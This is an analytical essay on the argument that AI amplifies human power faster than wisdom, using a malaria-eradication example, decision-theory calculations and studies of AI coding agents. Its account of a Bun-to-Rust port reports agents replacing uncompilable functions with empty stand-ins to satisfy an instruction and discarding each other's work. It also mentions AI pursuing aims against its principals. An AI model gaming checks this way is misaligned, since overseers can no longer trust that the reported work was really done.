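# Capability, foresight, judgment and values in arguments about AI amplification

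## The amplification argument and five things it could mean

The amplification argument, common in discussions of the risks of artificial intelligence, is that AI multiplies what people can do while their wisdom stays roughly the same, so their mistakes and bad aims do more damage than before. People earlier had the same worry about nuclear weapons. The argument concerns *principals*, the usual word for those who give an AI system instructions, whether they are private users, companies or governments.

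Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI multiplies what a principal can bring about.
2. The principal's wisdom does not grow at the same rate.
3. How things turn out depends on both.
4. So the expected harm from the principal's errors and bad aims rises.

The second premise requires less than it may seem to, because the argument still holds if wisdom grows too slowly. Suppose a principal gives a hundred orders a year, ten of them mistaken, and each mistaken order does one unit of harm. AI then makes every order ten times as consequential. If the principal errs as often as before, the yearly harm rises from 10 units to 100. If AI also helps the principal halve the number of errors, the harm still rises to 50 units. Errors would have to fall tenfold to keep it at 10.

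The conclusion is also modest. The ninety good orders have become ten times as consequential too, so the four lines don't show that people end up worse off on balance. Showing that would require a further claim, such as that some harms are irreversible or that destroying things is easier than protecting them.

### Amodei's statement of the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a much-discussed recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026). He writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have "the maturity to wield it". By this power he means AI that outdoes a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works at ten to a hundred times human speed.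 He thought in January that such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further, so the first premise of his version is partly a forecast.

The first of the essay's five groups of risks falls outside the amplification argument, because it concerns AI systems that pursue their own aims against their principals' wishes. The argument begins with the second group, where Amodei supposes that AI follows instructions, like a "country of mercenaries" for hire. He reasons that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. So far few people have had the ability, and those who have it seldom have the motive. A person who could release a plague, for example, is probably a trained molecular biologist with a career to lose. An AI system that can walk anyone through the work step by step would break that correlation. Amodei also adds a claim that the bare argument lacks, at least for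 biology, which is that attack has the advantage over defence. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across great numbers of people. He concedes that motive and ability may not coincide in practice, since a disturbed loner may not be suited to months of patient laboratory work, but he thinks this is weak protection.

The essay gives different accounts of what fails to keep pace. On the first page it is the maturity of "systems". By the last pages the outcome depends on the character and determination of the species, and then on its "strength and wisdom". The loner's defect is different again, since he wants to kill people. Commentators have supplied their own answers. A piece in Quartz describes the danger as "Power scales faster than institutions do", while Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* takes the metaphor of adolescence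 to mean that capability grows ahead of judgment, institutions or norms.

Amodei's later essays add to the list. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the "wise but ponderous" tree-creature of *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities and "make wise use of the time we gain". A follow-up essay gave a first figure for this slowdown. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the offer and finds it hopelessly small.

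These complaints call for different remedies. Extra time helps a legislature that knows what to do and is slow to do it, but it does not change a terrorist's motives. The word *wisdom* is too broad to be a good guide here. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing what AI systems optimise, argues that wisdom does not reduce to intelligence, prediction or even harmlessness, and cites cases in which formal obedience would have produced the wrong result. The second premise therefore needs more exact terms before anyone can check it.

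### One eradication programme, five failures

In an invented case, a health minister orders a team of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) to wipe out the mosquito that spreads malaria in twenty river districts. The agents buy the insecticide, schedule crews and drones, count the mosquitoes caught in traps and send the minister a weekly report. The programme fails in each of the five versions that follow, and each time it lacks one of five things but has the other four.

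Suppose first that the ministry has crews for only four of its twenty districts. It knows this and treats those four well, but malaria continues in the other sixteen. The ministry lacks *execution power*, the ability to carry out a chosen plan, which we can measure by scale, speed and reliability.

Now suppose the ministry has all the crews it needs but lacks one fact. The villages live on a small river fish that mainly eats this mosquito's larvae, and no survey has recorded this. The minister does run a trial, in an upland valley that seems as good a place as any, but the fish does not live there. The full programme goes ahead, the mosquito disappears, and two years later the fish is gone too. This is a failure of *factual knowledge*, meaning true and well-founded belief about how things are.

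*Predictive foresight* is the ability to assign accurate probabilities to future events, including the results of a given action. It can fail alone, as in a version of the story without the fish, where the ministry knows all the relevant facts about the rivers as they stand. These include the fact that a second mosquito, which carries dengue fever, breeds in small numbers at the edges of the same pools. A good forecaster with those facts would put the chance of the second species taking over the emptied pools at about 40 per cent, but the ministry puts it at 2 per cent. A one-season trial is too short to reveal the takeover, and dengue comes to all twenty districts.

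In the fourth version, the forecast is right. The agents report the figure of 40 per cent, note that it rests on thin data, and recommend a three-season trial in a single district, with bed nets and medicines to control malaria in the meantime. The minister reads the report and believes it, but orders spraying everywhere at once because the rains are near. She doesn't stop the spraying when the traps begin to fill with the second species. She wants to save children's lives and has the facts and the odds, but she lacks *practical judgment*, which is the ability to see which question matters, weigh what is relevant, know the limits of one's knowledge, and decide when to act, wait or stop.

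The last minister does all of this well. She runs the long trial, watches the traps and halts twice to correct the plan. But she wants the river people's land for her family. She has the agents choose an insecticide that kills fish as well as mosquitoes, tests it in one district to make sure, and sprays until the villages starve and leave. The programme does just what she meant it to do. Its only defect lies in the *goodness of ends*, that is, how far the aims a principal pursues are worth pursuing, taking everyone affected into account. (Some philosophers would deny that such a minister has practical judgment at all; they think that wisdom is a single thing and that good aims are part of it.)

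In the version where the ministry lacks means, the damage is the malaria that was already there. In the other four, the programme itself does harm, and greater means spread that harm further. An ignorant ministry with crews for twenty districts instead of four loses the fish in all twenty. Execution power is therefore the natural reading of the first premise, and the other four are candidates for the "wisdom" in the second. Amodei's Treebeard is an exception, because a government that knows what to do but takes years to do it lacks speed, which is part of execution power. The gap is then between the execution power of AI's users and that of the bodies meant to restrain them.

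Actual failures seldom come from lacking only one of the five. A minister with better practical judgment might have paid for a survey of the rivers and so learned about the fish. The definitions allow the five to help one another, as long as we can identify what was missing in a given failure and the answer is not the same for every failure.

### Having a quality and gaining from it

In the fourth version, the agents did see that the programme should begin with a trial, and they said so in their report. Their good judgment made no difference because the minister, who had the authority to ignore their advice, ignored it.

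An AI system can have a quality without its principal acting better because of it. The word *amplify* refers to the effect on the principal's actions. AI amplifies a quality when that quality contributes more to the outcome than it would if the same principal acted without AI. An excellent forecast, for example, leads to a better decision only if the principal asks for it, understands it, can tell it from a bad one, and acts on it.

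The reverse can happen too. If the minister had let the agents halt the spraying whenever they saw fit, the outcome would have reflected better practical judgment, though she would have been no wiser. But she would have given up some of her control over the programme.

Research on how people check the work of AI systems offers a real but imperfect example. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites the results of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a team of people and the model did no better than the model alone. The people may well have done better with the critic than without it. Still, adding a person to a capable system does not necessarily improve on the system's own performance, so researchers need to measure the system's score separately from the score of a person using it.

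*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) ties amplification more closely to the human side. It starts from the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's idea of intelligence amplification, the use of machines to increase a person's capability to approach complex problems. Amplification in this sense needs a human contribution, and the quality of that contribution determines how well it works. If machines do virtually all the thinking, they aren't augmenting a human. By that standard, agents that ran the whole malaria programme would amplify nobody. In the wider sense defined above, they would enormously amplify the minister's execution power, because they would still be carrying out her order. The wider sense is the useful one for an argument about harm. The paper also argues that handing routine computation to a machine frees a person for harder thinking, whereas handing over evaluation risks eroding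 the ability that makes the machine's help worth having. This point applies to both senses of amplification. If it is right, an AI with plenty of practical judgment could still weaken its principal's own.

The distinction also bears on a hope Amodei expresses at the end of his survey of risks, that people might use AI itself to "anticipate and prevent" the problems that rapid progress brings. Anticipating them takes foresight, which AI may come to have, but preventing them also requires somebody to act on the warning. Amodei adds his own conditions, including that the AI is trustworthy and works on our behalf, and says that none of this is guaranteed.

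### Three senses of "judgment"

*Judgment* is the most confusing word in this debate, because three groups of people use it to mean three different things. Forecasters and many psychologists use it to mean estimating probabilities. When they ask whether someone has good judgment about wars or elections, they check how often the events that person called 70 per cent likely actually happened. In the terms above, this is predictive foresight.

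Some economists use *judgment* for nearly the opposite. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction and reserves *judgment* for determining payoffs, meaning how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, by the same three economists, divides every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcomes. When a patient comes in with a pain, for example, the X-rays and blood tests are data and the diagnosis is a prediction.

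Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later model, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), divides judgment into two abilities. *Payoff judgment* is the ability to know which action to take in a given situation. A physician who has settled on a diagnosis still has to know what treatment it calls for, and in the model she knows this with some probability between 0 and 1, however accurate the diagnosis. *Opportunity judgment* is the ability to notice that something could be started or improved, as when a designer looks at a finished drawing and sees a better one. The model treats both as separate from implementation skill, such as the ability to do the drawing.

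In their model, Agrawal and colleagues find that as a tool improves, inequality between workers may first fall, because the tool replaces the skill of the best implementers, and later rise "through the amplification of differences in judgment". The word *amplify* can easily mislead here, because the later rise comes from a growing reward for judgment that some people already have. Others do not acquire that judgment by using the tool, although Agrawal and colleagues allow that generative AI may supply some of both kinds of judgment.

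The third sense is practical judgment, and the malaria programme shows how it differs from the other two. Estimating that the second mosquito has a 40 per cent chance of taking over is judgment in the forecasters' sense. Payoff judgment is knowing how bad a dengue epidemic would be compared with the malaria it replaced, and therefore what to do if the takeover were certain. It takes practical judgment to notice that the 40 per cent estimate rests on thin data, that a manageable trial would make it more reliable, and that a trap full of the wrong insect is a reason to stop.

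Payoff judgment and practical judgment overlap, since both involve weighing one result against another. But the economists' physician works from a fixed list of two diseases, so although she can choose how much effort to put into telling them apart, she cannot suspect that the patient has a third. The payoffs are also those of the decision-maker, whatever they are, so the minister who starved the villages may have had faultless payoff judgment. And an AI system that forecasts superbly has judgment in the first sense, but it might not have told any of the ministers to wait.

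## How each of the five enters a decision

Decision theorists break a choice into a list of options, a probability and a value for each possible outcome, and a rule for choosing. Under the usual rule, the chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option to get its *expected value*, and takes the option with the highest total. If the values measure what the chooser wants, the total is her *expected utility*.

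Execution power determines which options the principal has and how much happens once she picks one. A ministry with crews for four districts can't choose to spray twenty. Factual knowledge supplies the outcomes she considers, so a minister who has never heard of the river fish will leave out its disappearance, however carefully she calculates. Predictive foresight supplies the probabilities of those outcomes. The principal's ends supply the values she assigns to them, and her ends are good to the extent that those values match what the outcomes are worth when everyone affected is taken into account.

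Practical judgment enters the scheme at several points. People use it to write down the options, probabilities and values and to decide how far to trust them. This includes deciding whether a trial or a year's wait belongs among the options, whether a probability rests on enough data, and whether this is the right problem to work on. A calculator can then apply the rule, but people need practical judgment again to act on the answer. The minister who believed her agents' report but sprayed anyway failed at this last step.

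### The malaria plan in numbers

Suppose spraying will either work in all twenty districts or fail in all of them because the dengue mosquito takes over the emptied pools. Let one unit of scale be two districts. For each unit, the plan gains 10 if it works and loses 20 if it fails. On the best reading of the facts, the probability that it works is 0.6, but the minister believes it is 0.8.

She calculates that each unit of spraying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, so she goes ahead. The true value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If she can spray all twenty districts, she acts at scale 10, and the expected result is −20 instead of the +40 she expected. If she had known the probability was 0.6, she would not have sprayed the pools, and the result would have been 0 at any scale.

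Her mistake does damage because it puts her estimate on the wrong side of the break-even point. The plan is worth doing when 10*p* is more than 20(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. A minister who believed *p* was 0.9 when it was really 0.7 would be off by the same amount, but she would still be right to spray.

Scale multiplies a decision's result but never changes its sign. Reliability, which is also part of execution power, can change the sign. If better crews raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, each unit would be worth 7 − 6 = +1, and the full programme would be worth +10.

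Now let the agents offer a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the plan is going to work or fail. A well-meaning minister sprays only if the forecast is favourable. At scale 10 there are three cases to add up:

- The plan would work and the forecast is favourable. This has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and gains 100, which contributes +54.
- The plan would fail but the forecast is wrongly favourable. This has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and loses 200, which contributes −8.
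- The forecast is unfavourable, with the remaining probability of 0.42. She doesn't spray, and the contribution is 0.

The total is +46. She doesn't have to correct her belief of 0.8 beforehand, because an unfavourable forecast would lower it to about 0.31, well below break-even. Only a minister who started out more than about 95 per cent sure could take an unfavourable forecast properly into account and still spray. If she ignores the forecast, the result is −20, the same as with no forecast.

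A minister who wants the harm can use the same forecast by spraying when it is unfavourable. With probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 she sprays and the plan fails, which contributes −72 to the expected public result. With probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 she sprays and it works, which contributes +6. The total is −66. Without the forecast, knowing only that the plan had a 0.6 chance of working, she would have sprayed regardless, for an expected result of −20.

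| Minister | Forecast | Scale 1 | Scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means well, believes 0.8 | none, or ignored | −2 | −20 |
| Means well, knows it is 0.6 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Means well | heeded | +4.6 | +46 |
| Wants the harm, knows it is 0.6 | none | −2 | −20 |
| Wants the harm | heeded | −6.6 | −66 |

Factual knowledge and foresight are therefore *instrumental capabilities*, because they help an agent reach its ends whether those ends are good or bad. The orthogonality thesis similarly separates intelligence from final goals in general. Ignorance can even protect people. A malicious minister who shared the mistaken belief in 0.8 would have thought the spraying likely to do good on balance, and so would have left the villages alone.

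The table has no row for practical judgment, because every minister in it chooses between spraying and not spraying. A minister with better judgment might think of spraying two districts first and waiting to see the result. Suppose this trial reliably shows whether the plan works. The trial loses an expected 2 units, but in the 60 per cent of cases where it succeeds, she extends the plan to the other eighteen districts and gains 90 more, for an expected total of −2 + 0.6 × 90 = +52. She can see that the trial is better without an accurate forecast. Even if she puts the chance of success at 0.8, she would value the trial at 4 + 0.8 × 90 = +76, against +40 for spraying everywhere, so by her own figures she would gain from the trial as long as the delay lost her less than 36 units. But she has to think of the trial, and she has to stop if it fails, because carrying on regardless would bring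 the expected total back to −20.

A minister with bad aims can also use the trial. If the minister runs it and extends the spraying only when the spraying does harm, the expected result is −2 − 0.4 × 180 = −74.

### What free information promises

The well-meaning minister did better with the forecast than without it, which illustrates a general theorem. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument foreshadowed in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that only shifts the agent's probabilities, such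 as a glimpse of a mosquito in bad light.

Someone who looks first can pick a different option for each answer she might receive, while someone who decides now has to pick one option to cover them all. Since she can still pick the same option every time if that is best, looking first can't make her average result, as she expects it beforehand, any worse. For example, the minister who knows the 0.6 would abstain if she didn't look at the forecast, and would get 0. The forecast is favourable with probability 0.58, and spraying all twenty districts is then worth about +79. It is unfavourable with probability 0.42, and spraying is then worth about −157, so she abstains and gets 0. Her average if she looks is therefore 0.58 × 79, or about +46.

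The theorem requires that getting the information involve no expense, trouble or delay. Gathering it must also not change the facts, as a survey would if it frightened off the fish. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without such restrictions, and re-examines the proof's assumptions.

Even where the conditions hold, the promise is only about what the agent expects, given its own probabilities. Suppose the minister who knows the 0.6 buys a forecasting system that she believes is right 90 per cent of the time, but it is no better than a coin toss. She expects +46 from using it. Because she will actually spray half the time, at random, the expected result is −10. She would have done better to refuse the system and abstain. Her mistake is to overestimate the system's accuracy, and a principal who cannot check an AI system's record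 risks making the same mistake.

The guarantee also covers only the agent, because Good's proof uses only the agent's own values. It therefore applies to the malicious minister too. The forecast raises her expected utility from 20 to 66, and the people she is spraying lose the same 46 units.

### The best-looking of a hundred plans

Good's agent chooses from a fixed list of options, but AI can also lengthen the list. A minister whose AI agents can draft a hundred eradication plans in an afternoon has more to choose from, but she may also overestimate the plan she picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the result to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

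Suppose all hundred plans are worth nothing, and the agents judge each one with a random error that follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The minister picks the plan that looks best, and on average it will appear to be worth about 2.5 units. This overestimate grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly. It is 0.85 for three plans and 1.54 for ten in Smith and Winkler's examples, and about 2 for thirty according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

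The curse doesn't require the plans to be equally bad or the distributions to be bell curves. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this in two steps. The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan. By definition, its true value is no higher than the best plan's. The chosen plan is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best plan, whose error averages zero.

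Choosing a worthless plan does harm beyond disappointment only when a better option is available. Suppose the ministry also has a well-tested bed-net programme that it knows is worth exactly 1. At least one of the hundred worthless plans will almost certainly look better than that, so the minister will drop the nets.

Extra options still help when they differ in value and the estimates are accurate enough to show it. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) simulates a choice among three plans whose true values are evenly spaced around zero, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. With no spacing, the chooser finds the best plan a third of the time, no better than chance. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, she finds it 73 per cent of the time and overestimates her choice by 0.54 on average. When they are −3, 0 and 3, she finds it 98 per cent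 of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. The note corrects a simulation error that had made the curse seem to fade faster than it does.

A longer list of plans can lead to a better choice but also a bigger disappointment. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of ten plans then appears to be worth about 2.2 but is really worth about 1.1. The best-looking of a hundred appears to be worth 3.5 but is really worth about 1.8. The minister therefore gains by asking for a hundred plans, as long as she doesn't base her spending on the 3.5 estimate.

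In this example, the fix is to halve every estimate. More generally, Smith and Winkler recommend starting from a prior view of how much such plans are usually worth and using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the order of the plans stays the same and only the expectations fall. If some are much less reliable than others, the order can change, and the bed nets can rank first again. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from. More computing won't necessarily supply it, because somebody has to decide how far to distrust the analysis, and that takes practical judgment.

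Errors that all the estimates share weaken the curse, because an error that raises every plan's estimate equally gives none of them an advantage. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. But a shared error can still make every plan look worth doing. If all hundred eradication plans rest on the same mistaken estimate of the chance of a dengue takeover, the minister may choose the best of them and still be wrong to spray.

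### Prediction and payoffs

So far the minister has known that success gains 10 and failure loses 20. If she thought failure would lose only 10, the plan would look worth 6 − 4 = +2 per unit even at the correct probability of 0.6, and she would spray. Economists call knowledge of the payoffs "judgment". Agrawal and colleagues built their earlier model, in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, to find out what prediction is worth without judgment.

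In that model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff she knows, and a risky one, which will turn out either better or worse. The risky action's payoff depends on the state of the world, and she doesn't know which payoff goes with which state. Suppose the safe action has a payoff of 0, the risky one has a payoff of 10 or −20, and the chance of the good payoff is 0.6 in each of two equally likely states. The risky action is then worth −2 on average, so she chooses the safe one.

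If an AI system identifies the state with certainty, she knows, for example, that the second mosquito will take over, but not how an outbreak of dengue compares with the malaria it replaces. Her expected result from the risky action is still −2, so she still chooses the safe one, and the prediction does not improve her result. If she could also work out the payoffs without using any time or resources, she would take the risk in the 60 per cent of cases where it is better than the safe action, and her expected result would be 6. If she knew the payoffs but not the state, she would take the risk only if it were better in both states, which has a probability of 0.36, and her expected result would be 3.6.

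In this example each ability makes the other more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues find that this isn't always so, because in their model it takes time to work out payoffs. Prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other, if the decision-maker is slow at this, but they can become substitutes if she is quick. Without a prediction she may have to think through both states, so better judgment helps her twice, whereas with a prediction she thinks through only one. The model also assumes that only people can exercise judgment, an assumption the three economists relaxed in their later work.

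### Opportunities and improved tools

In their July 2025 model, Agrawal and colleagues turn from single decisions to work that somebody improves step by step. At each step the worker notices something worth improving with probability *g*, which is her opportunity judgment. If she notices something, she makes the improvement, gains *M* after subtracting the cost of her effort, and gets another chance. If she notices nothing, the work ends. Its expected value *V* therefore satisfies *V* = *g*(*M* + *V*), and solving for *V* gives

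*V* = *gM* / (1 − *g*).

A worker with *g* = 0.5 makes one improvement on average before she runs out of ideas, and a worker with *g* = 0.9 makes nine. If a tool raises *M* from 1 to 3, the first worker's output rises from 1 to 3 and the second's from 9 to 27. The tool triples both outputs and widens the gap between them from 8 to 24, though neither worker notices more than before.

In the same formula, a small loss of judgment can greatly reduce the number of improvements. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a fully automated system has to work with judgment fixed in advance, and so misses some of the openings that a person would notice. If it misses one in ten of them, the better worker's 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the average number of improvements falls from 9 to about 4.3. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, since a person with a good tool becomes harder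 to beat. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the automated system notices fewer openings than a person. Under the formula, an AI system that noticed more openings than its user would average more improvements.

Unlike opportunity judgment, payoff judgment does not always complement the tool. It helps only when the work it is applied to succeeds, and a tool can lead people to try less hard. Suppose a physician working alone reaches a useful diagnosis 80 per cent of the time with great effort. With an AI system she does much less work and reaches one 70 per cent of the time. She may be better off because she saves so much effort, but she has fewer useful diagnoses to apply her knowledge of treatments to, so better payoff judgment is worth less to her than before. In the general model, payoff judgment complements the tool only if the success rate rises once the user has adjusted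 her effort, as it does in the medical example that Agrawal and colleagues work through. In another version, the fall in effort exactly cancels the help from the tool, so the success rate does not change and payoff judgment does not affect the tool's value.

They also point out that payoff judgment can do harm. A physician who doesn't know how to treat a disease does nothing when she wrongly diagnoses it, while one who knows the treatment gives it to a patient who doesn't have the disease. Their model assumes that the gains from correct treatment make up for this harm.

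All of this is theory from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and Agrawal and colleagues note that hardly any empirical work measures implementation skill and the two kinds of judgment separately. More important for the amplification argument, *V* counts only what the worker gains. If she is a minister who wants the villagers' land, noticing an improvement means noticing a better way to drive them out. If the villagers lose as much from each improvement as she gains, then with *g* = 0.9 they lose 9 units without the tool and 27 with it. Under a duller minister with the same aims and *g* = 0.5, they would lose 1 unit without it and 3 with it.

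## Execution power

Executing a plan often means doing many steps at once, increasingly without supervision. Unsupervised work makes execution power harder to separate from practical judgment, because no plan settles every step in advance. If the health minister orders spraying in twenty districts and a road floods, someone has to decide what the crews do. An agent that reroutes the crews is still executing the plan, but one that drains the pools instead of spraying them has chosen a different means. Agents make more of these choices the longer they work alone, so a test of long unsupervised tasks also measures some skill in choosing means.

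### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this kind in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has timed paid, skilled professionals doing most of them. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half.

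A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

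In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The notice doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, so it needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail at. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the tasks in the original set took people 16 hours at most. If the current set also has few tasks longer than that, METR can tell that a model has reached about 16 hours but has too little data to tell how far beyond that it has gone.

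Even a trustworthy 16-hour horizon would not mean that AI could take over two days of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its estimates of how long they take people are closer to the times of a new hire or freelancer than of someone who knows the project. A ministry would also want a success rate far above 50 per cent before leaving twenty districts to AI. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, but says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

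### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI agents supervised by an engineer have already finished a much larger job than any in METR's set. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, his widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

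The translation took 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, together writing about 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the code, not the writer's reasoning. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. He adopted the new version once every test passed.

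The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If he is right, the port was finished about 33 times faster and took about a hundredth of the labour. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and nobody can check his estimate. However, The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. The port works. Willison (2026) inspected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found it running on the Rust version. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed.

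Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and made the main decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once, to copy the old code's structure instead of improving it, and to try three files before the other 1,445. The agents sometimes chose bad methods. Several of them shared one copy of the code and ran commands that put aside or discarded each other's work. When he asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. This met the instruction but defeated its purpose, so he had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

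He says that without AI he would never have attempted the port and would have kept fixing crashes one at a time. The agents' execution power gave him a new option, but noticing it took what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment.

### More code, few more releases

Sumner needed a large amount of code and had a good way to test it. Most software must go through several more stages before it is useful to anyone. On GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, a developer saves batches of changes as *commits*, submits them for others to review in a *pull request*, and eventually packages the program as a *release*.

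Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI affected each stage, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. They went back a year because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

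| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that the developer supervises as they work | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

The estimated total increase from all the tools, including agents that work alone, is 180 per cent for commits, 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases. Agents that work alone contribute nothing to the figure for releases because they cannot publish a release themselves. In a September 2026 account of the research, MIT Sloan notes that developers put more apps into the popular app stores without a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

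Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking percentages with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, such as reviewing. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by *A* and the further effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 per cent. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3 and means that code is a poor replacement for reviewing. If *θ* is 0.5, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by 24 per cent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent.

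The results fit this model, but other factors could contribute. Releases rose gradually over the 30 weeks, so some of the gain may not have appeared yet. AI tools tend to write wordy code, which would inflate the first column of the table. Demand may also be weak. The share of new apps that fail to reach even a modest audience has risen, but Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether these apps are poor or users have not found them yet.

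The developers also chose when to start using AI, and people may take up a new tool just as they are about to get busy. To see how much this timing matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, their commits showed a lasting rise of 23 per cent. Even if that whole rise were due to timing, most of the rise for AI agents would remain.

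### Twice the pull requests

Demirer and colleagues had data only on public projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

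That comparison also reflects everything else that changed at the company over the same period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give an average rise of 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

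The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests.

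Reduced human review may be common elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in its open-source sample closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points in review rates between AI-assisted and other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

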